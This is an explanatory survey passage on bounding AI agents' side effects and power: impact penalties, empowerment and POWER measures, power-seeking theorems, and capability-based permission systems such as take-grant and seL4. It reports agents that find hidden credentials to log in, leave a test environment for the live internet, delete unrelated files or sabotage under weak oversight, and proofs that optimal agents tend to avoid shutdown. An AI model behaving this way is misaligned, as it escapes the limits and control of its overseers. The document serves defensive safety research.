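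The agent's behaviour was sensitive to the penalty weight, λ. The standard setting raised λ gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the gridworlds, any λ above 1 had prevented the agent from finishing, because finishing ended the game and with it every auxiliary goal. Lindner and colleagues warn against starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, because the range of good weights can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

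They also doubt that a measure can work without any notion of value. In their example, an agent running a chemical plant is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen, and no choice of λ corrects this.

### Work since 2025

Researchers have continued to use the idea, though usually in altered form. An agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) estimates how its actions would change the value of imagined situations, and pays for the reductions relative to the stepwise baseline. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to agents built on language models, for which nobody can calculate attainable utilities exactly. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each action that the agent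 proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default action. After each step, the program adjusts the weight:

next λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and harmless steps gradually make it less cautious. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the default action is harmless and someone observes the losses.

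One experiment compared an adaptive agent with one using AUP at a fixed weight, on a grid full of animals whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter. Both agents harmed an animal on about 23% of steps, but the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed-weight agent. In a sample winter run, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares. The adaptive agent visited 36 squares but did more harm, with a harm score of 55 against 19. In a separate coding experiment, weaker models kept a stronger agent's rate of sabotage close to the chosen target, but the agent solved fewer tasks than it did without oversight.

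A bound on the rate of harm is of little use against rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. An agent that destroys a company's last copy of its data once in ten thousand steps is well within a 5% target.

Other recent work on language-model agents mostly measures side effects without penalising them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links relative reachability to such agents and notes that researchers have mainly considered the effects of tools when evaluating agents. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers coding agents that complete a harmless request but also, for example, delete unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 tasks to count the changes an agent makes outside what the user authorised, so it judges changes by whether they were permitted, not by whether they remove options. Lost options are central to *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), where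 reading something can prevent an agent from making a change it needs to make later. A penalty for lost options would miss this effect if the state description left out what the agent had read.

### What the file server would charge

The file server example shows how these penalties rank harms. The reachability penalty here is undiscounted, uses the stepwise baseline and counts only losses. Nothing on this server changes by itself, so rollouts make no difference, and the penalty is the number of states that an action makes unreachable, divided by eight. The attainable utility penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which scores 1 if the data exists at the end, either live or in the backup, and 0 otherwise.

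| Situation | Action | Reachable states before → after | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both copies exist, notice unsent | Delete data | 8 → 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copies exist, notice unsent | Delete backup | 8 → 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both copies exist, notice unsent | Send notice | 8 → 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Backup gone, notice unsent | Delete data (the last copy) | 4 → 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

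Deleting the data carries no penalty at first because the agent can restore it. (With γ = 0.99, the extra step would add a penalty of about 0.005.) Relative reachability also sensibly penalises deleting the backup, since that makes the next mistake permanent. But destroying the last copy carries a penalty of only 0.25, half the penalty for sending a notice at the start. Sending the notice after the backup has gone also carries a penalty of 0.25, so the measure then ranks telling the customers something and losing all their data as equally bad.

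Deleting both the backup and the data does incur a larger penalty than the notice, 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in either order. Relative reachability is therefore sensitive to magnitude, but the sensitivity fades quickly because each irreversible step leaves fewer states for the next one to remove. With a hundred vases that nobody can mend, breaking the first halves the number of reachable states and adds a penalty of 0.5, breaking the second adds 0.25, and the total for all hundred is just under 1.

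Attainable utility puts the whole charge on the loss of the last copy, which is the right ranking, because someone who had already thought of data loss chose a goal about data. Had the goal been "the notice is unsent at the end", the four charges would be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Random goals don't solve this problem either. If each goal gives every final state a random value between 0 and 1, the average charges, before scaling, are about 0, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.13. The charge for losing the last copy is now higher than for sending the first notice, but sending the notice after the backup has gone would also carry a charge of 0.13, since either action leaves two states.

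Relative reachability therefore needs no choice of goals, but it ranks the harm incorrectly. Attainable utility gets the ranking right only when the goal is well chosen, and even then it assigns no penalty for deleting the backup unless the model includes the possibility of disk failure.

A large enough reward can also outweigh either penalty. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for freeing disk space, the last copy is the only thing left to delete, and λ is 0.67, the standard setting in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. Under attainable utility, the agent still gains 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 by deleting the data, so it does. Under relative reachability, it gains about 0.83. To prevent the deletion under relative reachability, the developer would have to raise λ above 4. The penalty for sending a notice at the start would then exceed 2, even if customers needed to hear from the company, and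 a higher reward for freeing disk space could still outweigh the penalty for deleting the data. If the developer instead removes the agent's ability to delete the backup, no reward of any size can lead to the loss of both copies, as long as the model of the server is right.

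## The case for measuring the options an agent holds

In the earlier example, the developer gave the file agent a bank account and permission to hire contractors, and the proof that it couldn't lose all the data still held. Most people would trust the agent less after that change, because it could now do far more, including things nobody had thought to rule out. Supporters of the third view want a measurement that reflects the change. They would estimate how many different futures an agent can bring about, regardless of its goals, and keep that number under a cap.

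The case for measuring an agent's options rests on the claim that options help with almost any goal. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that because power is useful for pursuing objectives, AI systems with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it. A developer who doesn't know an agent's goals can at least measure its options. Relative reachability also counts options, but it treats their loss as the harm, while this approach treats an agent having too many as the danger.

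### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure, *empowerment*, in 2005. It treats the agent's actions as a message and the future state as what arrives at the other end. If someone could work out from the final state which actions the agent had chosen, the message got through. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, and Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, define k-step empowerment as the capacity of this one:

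E(s) = max over p of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's sequence of k actions, S′ is the state after them, and p gives the probability that the agent picks each sequence. H(S′) is the entropy of the final state, or the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the actions. The difference, I, is the mutual information between A and S′.

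In a deterministic world, this reduces to counting. Suppose the agent can reach n different states in k steps.

1. The actions settle the final state, so H(S′ | A) = 0 and I = H(S′).
2. The entropy of something with n possible values is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all n are equally likely.
3. The agent can make them equally likely by taking one action sequence for each state and picking among those sequences with probability 1/n.

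Empowerment is therefore log₂ n, where n counts the states reachable after exactly k steps instead of within k steps. The two counts are the same on the file server, so its reachable sets of 1, 4, 7 and 8 states give an empowerment of 0, 2, 2.81 and 3 bits. The empowerment of a deterministic system follows directly from its reachable set, and capping it at b bits limits the agent to 2ᵇ reachable states.

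The original definition of empowerment uses the agent's sensor readings instead of the full state. This makes sense for a robot deciding where to go, but it is a poor choice for a safety measure because an agent that cannot see the backup could destroy it without changing its measured empowerment. The rest of this section therefore uses full states.

### What changes with noise

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states the agent can bring about. Suppose the file agent has one step left and can either delete the last copy or do nothing. If deletion always works, its empowerment is 1 bit, or two effective states. If deletion works 90% of the time, its empowerment is 0.76 bits, or about 1.7 effective states. At 50% it is 0.32 bits, and at 1% it is about 0.005 bits, even though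 the reachable set contains two states in every case.

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, not how dangerous it is. If an agent destroys data by accident one time in a hundred, that possibility adds almost nothing to its empowerment. If all of an agent's available actions led to the same disaster, its empowerment would be zero, because its choice would make no difference.

In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a taxi drives on a grid of 25 squares and moves in a random direction 20% of the time. Its three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which corresponds to roughly 5 to 16 effective states. Empowerment was low in the corners and higher in the middle of the grid. It also rose near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up gave the taxi an extra way to change its environment.

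In a system with continuous variables and no noise, every action usually leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere and is uninformative. Jung and colleagues avoid this by adding a small amount of random noise, which makes very close states indistinguishable. The result depends on how much noise the analyst adds, so a cap in bits means little for such a system until someone has also fixed the resolution.

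Sampling can underestimate an agent's options. An agent with five actions per step has 5ᵏ possible sequences over k steps, so researchers often test only a random selection. Salge and colleagues report that this could miss places such as a bridge that leads to a large new area but that only a few sequences cross. An underestimate is worse than an overestimate for a safety cap, because it could let an agent exceed the cap.

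### Holding options and using them

An agent can have many options without using any. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker on a peak with many trails down, who can stay there or take one of them. *Potential empowerment* is the most information the agent's choices could carry into the future from a given state. *Effective empowerment* is the information that a particular set of behaviours does carry. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, while one trained for effective empowerment learns to go down by many different routes.

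Their definition differs from the original in two ways. First, the agent chooses among *skills*, which are policies that can react to events, instead of fixed sequences of actions. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that sees a deletion fail can try again, which a fixed sequence allows for only if it already contains a second attempt. Second, the future state is sampled at a random time, and the discount factor γ determines how far ahead that time tends to be.

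Researchers had long suspected that empowered states are central ones, from which much of the world is within easy reach. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this. Each policy produces a probability distribution over future states, and P(s) is the set of all the distributions the agent can produce from s. Then:

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of KL(p ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q. The formula chooses q to minimise the distance of the farthest p from it, much as one finds the centre of the smallest circle around a set of points. Potential empowerment is that minimum distance, which corresponds to the circle's radius. If only the final state counts, the minimising q for the file server gives each of the eight states a probability of 1/8. The distributions farthest from it put the agent in one state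 for certain, at a distance of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Potential empowerment also measures time saved. Suppose the file agent has eight skills, each leading to a different final state. It needs eight attempts on average to reach a particular state if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it commits to the right skill. Ji and colleagues show that potential empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers, here log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. Doorways tend to score highly because an agent standing in one gains a lot by committing to go left or right. In Ji and colleagues' tests on a grid divided by a wall, the most empowered squares followed the position of the door when γ was 0.95. When γ was 0.5, which shortens the horizon, they could lie in the middle of each half instead.

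In another test, a key at the top of a hallway gave access to otherwise closed parts of the grid. The agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the area it had opened up, although it received no reward for doing either. A password would be the equivalent of the key for a software agent.

### When empowerment and usefulness come apart

Christoph Salge and co-authors had conjectured in 2014 that seeking empowerment prepares an agent for a wide range of tasks. Ji and colleagues prove part of this for worlds with a finite number of states. Once the agent has learned its skills, someone draws a random reward for each state, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most on average. The rewards follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the simplest case gives every state the same variance, equal to the number of states. If J is the agent's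 average result over many such draws, then:

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of skill and the future state, so the bound is about half of I. For the eight skills on the file server, the bound guarantees an average reward of at least 1.03. The actual average is about 4.03, so the bound can be very loose. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, it was tightest when the agent had firm control over a few distinct regions.

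More empowerment doesn't always mean more usefulness, though. Suppose an agent can reliably reach either of two states from one position, while from another it can aim for any of three but often misses. Ji and colleagues give a case like this in which the first position has more empowerment but the second has a higher average reward.

The gap can be unlimited in a continuous world. An agent may have any number of skills that lead to distinguishable results, all so close together that every smooth reward function values them almost equally. For example, a robot arm that can stop at a million positions within one millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment but can hardly do anything with it. The guarantee also fails when rewards vary more in some directions than in others, because the agent may have a lot of control but almost none over the things that matter.

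These results concern rewards, but a safety measure has the same problem with harms. An agent whose only choice is whether to delete the last copy of a company's data has 1 bit, yet it can do more harm than the robot arm, which has 20 bits and is harmless.

### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment from records of what agents did. It measures how much an agent's next action reveals about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. A neural network is trained to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one, with and without the action, and the difference between the two scores gives the estimate. The network also learns to treat two descriptions of the same situation as similar, which simple counting would not do. In small puzzles, where the researchers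 could calculate the true values, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

They then tested agents built on four language models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of replica websites. Estimated empowerment rose with the reward the agents earned on three of the four sites, but not on the shopping site, where tasks also required reasoning about prices.

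In the test most relevant to safety, the researchers changed the shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in. An agent using GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (The score is an estimate of mutual information, so it can be negative even though true mutual information can't.) The agent received no reward for logging in, and the estimator had not been programmed to recognize passwords. A monitor based on this method could therefore detect that an agent had gained access to something without needing a list of everything the agent shouldn't access.

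The method also gave some high scores that did not reflect capability. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the method counted as influence. On the Reddit replica, an agent using the Qwen model scored highly despite doing its tasks badly, because in 40% of runs it left the replica for outside sites such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to measure capability, but the high score would be a success for a safety monitor, since the agent had left its test environment for the live internet.

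Their measure doesn't capture influence over what other agents believe and decide, which is a serious gap for an agent that sends emails. Because it measures effective empowerment, it would also give a low score to an agent that gained access and then did nothing with it. A cap on what the agent *could* do has to be based on potential empowerment, and Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises it at scale in high-dimensional continuous worlds.

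### POWER

Empowerment counts distinguishable futures without asking what they are worth. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, written POWER, is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and V(s) is the agent's attainable utility on R from state s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

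As γ approaches 1, the time the agent takes to reach a state matters less and less. On the file server, where the agent can stay in any state by doing nothing, POWER approaches the average reward of the best state it can reach. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that all n reachable states have a reward below x is xⁿ, so the highest reward averages n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), gives a simple example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the values 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these three outcomes in any order, death is the best outcome in two of the six possible arrangements and a fruit is the best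 in the other four. Swapping death's value with a fruit's turns any arrangement that favours death into one that favours survival.

The general theorem applies when the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another. At least as many arrangements of any reward function then favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because a switched-off agent has only one future.

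The file server example shows what "tends to" means in numbers. If eight different rewards are assigned to the eight states in every possible way, each state has the highest reward in an eighth of the assignments. As γ approaches 1, leaving the server as it was at the start is therefore optimal in only an eighth of them, while destroying both copies, which is the outcome in the two harmful states, is optimal in a quarter. If shutdown is added as a ninth outcome that the agent can accept or avoid at the start, avoiding it is optimal in 8/9 of the assignments.

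The theorems assume that the world is finite, that the agent observes it completely, and that the agent follows an optimal policy. They also require a symmetry between the two sets of futures that real environments rarely have exactly. "Most" here means most arrangements of the rewards, all weighted equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose a good reward function rather than pick one at random.

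Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. It only has to be *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging its settings can change its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. This excludes an agent that goes left whatever its settings, but includes one controlled by a dial with six positions, only one of which leads to death, even if that agent doesn't maximise anything.

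### Power without a single number

POWER depends on which reward functions the analyst averages over. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to avoid that choice. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. In his account, one position has at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery that the other does.

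On the file server, an agent has more power in this sense before the backup is deleted than after, because it can always delete the backup and carry on from there. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose a position with strictly more power than one with less. "Randomly drawn" means that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, as a large sum of money might, such an agent is practically certain to choose the larger set.

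The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it true by definition, and therefore uninteresting, that power is useful. Tarsney replies that the results have consequences for behaviour, since an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. The results also cover more specific goals such as survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left.

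However, the ordering doesn't rank every pair of states. In one state of the server, the agent has sent the notice but both copies still exist. In another, the backup is gone but the notice is unsent. The agent can reach four states from each, but neither set includes the other, so neither state ranks above the other.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are eight outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other seven at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 0.3, leaving 0.1 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the others prefers the first position, because it guarantees a satisfactory result, while the second gives one with probability 0.9. An agent that wants one particular outcome and nothing else prefers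 the second, because 0.3 is better than 1/7. Neither position gives both agents more power, so any ranking of the two will wrongly predict at least one agent's choice.

The exception is an agent close to absolute power, which could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position helps with nearly every goal, so Tarsney expects the theory to predict a lot about an AI system that has a good chance of reaching it. The theory predicts much less about a system with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

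### What the theorems predict

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems do little to show that AI systems will take power from people. An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were safe, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering humanity.

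Thorstad's most awkward example for Turner and colleagues, "Dreamland", replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. If this correctly predicts what agents would do, developers have an easy way to make them harmless, but if it fails because a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour.

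The deeper objection is to rearranging rewards at all. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. But that person was unlikely to end up with the swapped values, and adding more crimes to their options doesn't make them more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that a capable, reasonably trained AI system is in a similar position.

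The best formal reply to this objection predates it. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) rearrange only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training. Training doesn't constrain those rewards, so every rearrangement fits the agent's training behaviour equally well. Suppose the agent can accept shutdown or continue in a new situation, and some goal makes shutdown the better choice. A new goal can be made by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other many times, so it avoids shutdown under the new goal. If there are n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training.

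This answers part of the objection, because training can rule out robbery in familiar streets without settling what the agent wants somewhere entirely new. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks it at random from all the goals consistent with that training, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Thorstad would especially reject the random choice, since people and language models carry what they have learned into new situations. How well they do so has to be tested by experiment, and Thorstad's evidence is thin. It is largely GPT-4o's answers to hypothetical questions, which reveal little about how an agent with tools behaves. Krakovna and Kramar's n also includes any states in Dreamland, so their result is about avoiding shutdown and doesn't show that the agent would harm anyone.

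A developer can accept all of Thorstad's criticisms and still want a cap on the states an agent can reach. The theorems predict what agents will try to do, whereas a cap limits what an agent could do if its goals turned out to be bad. Companies similarly limit spending on company credit cards without evidence that most employees would steal. Dreamland is a problem for the cap too, however, because a measure that counts states includes the ones involving sheep.

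### Three positions on the file server

The table compares the measures in the long run, with rewards that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Position | Reachable states | Empowerment | Average best reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both copies exist, notice unsent | 8 | 3 bits | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Backup gone, notice unsent | 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Both copies gone, notice unsent | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

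Each position's reachable states include those of the position below it, so Tarsney's ordering gives the same ranking.

The average best reward levels off as the number of states grows. One more state adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is 0.083 for an agent with two states and 0.011 for an agent with eight. The gain shrinks because no reward can exceed 1, and the best of eight random rewards is usually close to that already. An agent with a thousand reachable states averages 0.999 and one with a million averages 0.999999. Their empowerment is about 10 and 20 bits, so a cap in bits distinguishes them far more clearly.

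The flattening comes from the choice of rewards. Suppose one of the eight states, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The average best reward is then n/8, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three positions and doesn't flatten. The earlier rewards describe agents that are easy to please, while these describe agents that want one particular thing. Anyone who caps POWER is therefore also assuming something about what agents want.

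All three measures fall as the agent does more damage. An agent over its limit could get back under it by deleting the backup, so a developer shouldn't simply reward an agent for having few options. The developer would have to enforce the cap by removing permissions in advance, and the measures don't indicate which ones to remove. An agent that lacks permission to delete the backup scores the same on all three measures as an agent on a server whose backup is already gone. Both can reach four states and have 2 bits of empowerment and an average best reward of 0.80, but the first can never lose all the data, while the second could lose it all with one action.

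The main attraction of a cap is that it needs no list of harms, but for the same reason it treats every option alike. If the file agent is given a private notepad with 20 on/off cells, its empowerment rises from 3 bits to 23. Removing either its ability to delete the backup or one cell of the notepad would then lower its empowerment to 22 bits.

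## The case for limiting permissions instead of predicting states

The fourth view comes from computer security. The developer sets the agent's permissions instead of trying to forecast the world, and a program works out what the agent could do with them, including what further access it could gain. On the file server, the developer would remove the right to delete backups. The earlier analysis found that this leaves four reachable states at any horizon, none of them harmful.

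Most software has far more access than it needs. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives the example of a solitaire game, which only has to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save one file. On an ordinary computer it runs with all of its user's access, so it could read the user's email without breaking any rule of the operating system. The paper also compares two Unix commands for copying a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes two file names to the cp program, which therefore needs access to every file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files first, so the cat program could do its job with access to nothing else. An agent that holds the password to a whole cloud account is like cp, because it has access to much more than the files its task involves.

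### The safety question

Removing a permission achieves little if the agent can get it back. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formalized this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They describe a system by an access matrix, with a row for each subject (something active, such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the matrix by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give any other subject the right to delete it.

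The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't already contain it. This is a reachability problem in which the matrix is the state and the commands are the actions.

Suppose an administrator owns the backup and the agent has no rights over it. The agent could still gain the right to delete it, because the administrator could grant that right. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether the agent can gain the right. Without the administrator, nobody owns the backup, so if only owners can grant deletion rights, the agent can never get one.

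No algorithm can answer the safety question for every possible set of commands. To prove this, Harrison and colleagues build a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer with a limitless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The construction goes like this:

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
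2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject under the head has a second right over itself, which stands for the machine's internal state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Take the rule "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and go into state p". The command checks that one subject owns a second, and that the second has rights q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X, gives the second subject Y, and gives the first subject p.
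4. If the head moves past the last cell, the command creates a new subject.

At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine move by move. The right that represents the machine's final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, no algorithm can decide safety for every matrix and set of commands.

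The proof relies on commands that create new subjects without limit. If nothing can create subjects or objects, the number of possible matrices is finite and a search will settle the question, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. They call such systems "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in the analysis of how hard this restricted case is.)

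Miller and Shapiro argue that the theorem shows only how easy it is to design permission rules that make safety undecidable. They object to the common reading that nobody can ever decide whether a permission system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers can choose a grammar that passes a known test. A developer can likewise choose the permission system an agent runs under, even though they can't choose how the world works.

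### Rules that allow a fast answer

In the 1970s Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder developed a permission system with a fast answer, the take-grant model. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, represents the system as a graph in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Two of the possible rights are special, *take* and *grant*, and subjects can change the graph in just four ways:

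- **Take:** if x has *take* over y, x can copy any of y's rights for itself.
- **Grant:** if x has *grant* over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can delete any of its own rights.

When every vertex in the graph is a subject, p can obtain a right over q if and only if some subject s already has that right and a chain of *take* or *grant* arrows connects p to s.

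Rights can flow in either direction along an arrow. If s has *take* over p, s can take rights from p directly, but p can also get a right from s if the two cooperate. First, p creates an object n and holds *take* and *grant* over it. Then s takes the *grant* right over n from p and uses it to give n the right in question, and p takes that right from n.

None of the four rules can connect two groups of subjects unless a *take* or *grant* arrow already links them. One search of the current graph therefore gives an answer that holds after any number of steps, however many new objects the subjects create. The search takes time proportional to the number of vertices and arrows. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition because they can't apply rules themselves, but the test still runs in linear time.

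The take-grant model gives up generality. Harrison and colleagues let a designer write any commands, whereas Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that take-grant fixes both the operations and the tests that come before them. A company that wanted two administrators to approve every transfer of a right couldn't express that as a take-grant rule.

The basic test also assumes that everyone cooperates, which is too pessimistic if the administrators are trustworthy. Snyder gives a second linear-time test for whether p could obtain a right without any original holder granting it. The main condition is that p could obtain the *take* right over one of the holders. Snyder also shows how to calculate the minimum number of subjects needed for a transfer, so a developer can see how many would have to misbehave.

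### Permission and authority

Now suppose the file agent's notice goes to a maintenance program, which has permission to delete backups. The agent can send the program messages, but no *take* or *grant* arrow, or chain of them, connects the two. The take-grant test correctly shows that the agent will never have the right to delete a backup. But if the program deletes the backup whenever a notice arrives, the agent can cause all the data to be lost in two steps, by sending the notice and deleting the live copy. The agent still has four reachable states, but one of them is now harmful, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed.

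Mark Miller, in *Robust Composition*, distinguishes between *permission*, what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and *authority*, every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In Miller's example, a program called Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file. Another program, Alice, has that permission and writes whatever Bob requests, so Bob has the authority to write to the file. Information can also pass indirectly. Bishop points out that someone who is shown a document learns its contents without having the right to read it, and uses a separate set of rules to trace such flows.

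Miller compares several quantities a developer could check before approving a set of permissions. The last two columns apply them to the question of whether the agent could get the backup deleted.

| Quantity | Difficulty of calculating it | Safe to rely on? | Program deletes on request | Program only files notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current permissions | Trivial | No | No | No |
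| Bound on future permissions, from the layout of permissions | Easy | No | No | No |
| Actual future authority | Intractable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bound on authority, from the layout of permissions | Easy | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Bound on authority, from the layout and some programs' behaviour | "Interesting" | Yes | Maybe | No |

The two bounds on authority are over-approximations, so a "maybe" can be a false alarm. The bound that is easier to compute assumes every program is hostile. It would reject the file server even if the maintenance program only filed notices, and on a large network, where most programs can send messages to many others, it would reject almost everything. The tighter bound requires analysing the maintenance program's code, which is much easier than analysing the agent.

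Programs can also reduce an agent's authority, as Railway's 48-hour delay before permanent deletion does. An analysis of the layout alone would still find a path from the agent to the data but would miss the delay. Miller argues that researchers who left such programs out of their models wrongly claimed to have proved that certain permission systems couldn't enforce basic policies, such as withdrawing a right after granting it.

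The systems Miller had in mind use *capabilities*. A capability identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. Programs affect each other only by sending messages to objects for which they hold capabilities, and they get new capabilities only by creating an object or receiving a capability in a message. Two groups with no capability between them can therefore never become connected, and a search of the graph gives a bound on authority as well as permission. The bound does not cover covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of a program's activity. Miller defined these ideas informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions based on a small programming language.

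### A kernel that provably confines authority

A bound on permissions can fail if the software that enforces it has a bug. In an operating system, that software is the kernel, which controls access to memory and carries messages between programs. The seL4 kernel uses capabilities. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two theorems about this kernel using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

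The developer writes a policy, which divides the system into components and lists the authority each has over the others. There are seven kinds of authority, including reading, writing, sending and receiving. The seventh, "Everything", means complete control and covers anything that doesn't fit the other six. The *integrity* theorem shows that, while a component is running, a call to the kernel changes only what the policy allows that component to change. The *authority confinement* theorem shows that if the capabilities in the system fit the policy before a call, they still fit it afterwards. Each call starts where the last one ended, so the bound holds for any number of calls.

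Both theorems require that the policy not give the running component complete control over any other, and that it treat components that can pass capabilities to each other as one. Sewell and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks and must keep information from passing between the networks. Its router is a full copy of Linux, with millions of lines of unverified code. Nobody has to examine that code for the theorems to limit what the router can do, and they would apply equally to an AI agent in its place. The small program that starts and reconnects the router has access to both networks, so the theorems don't cover it and someone has to verify it separately.

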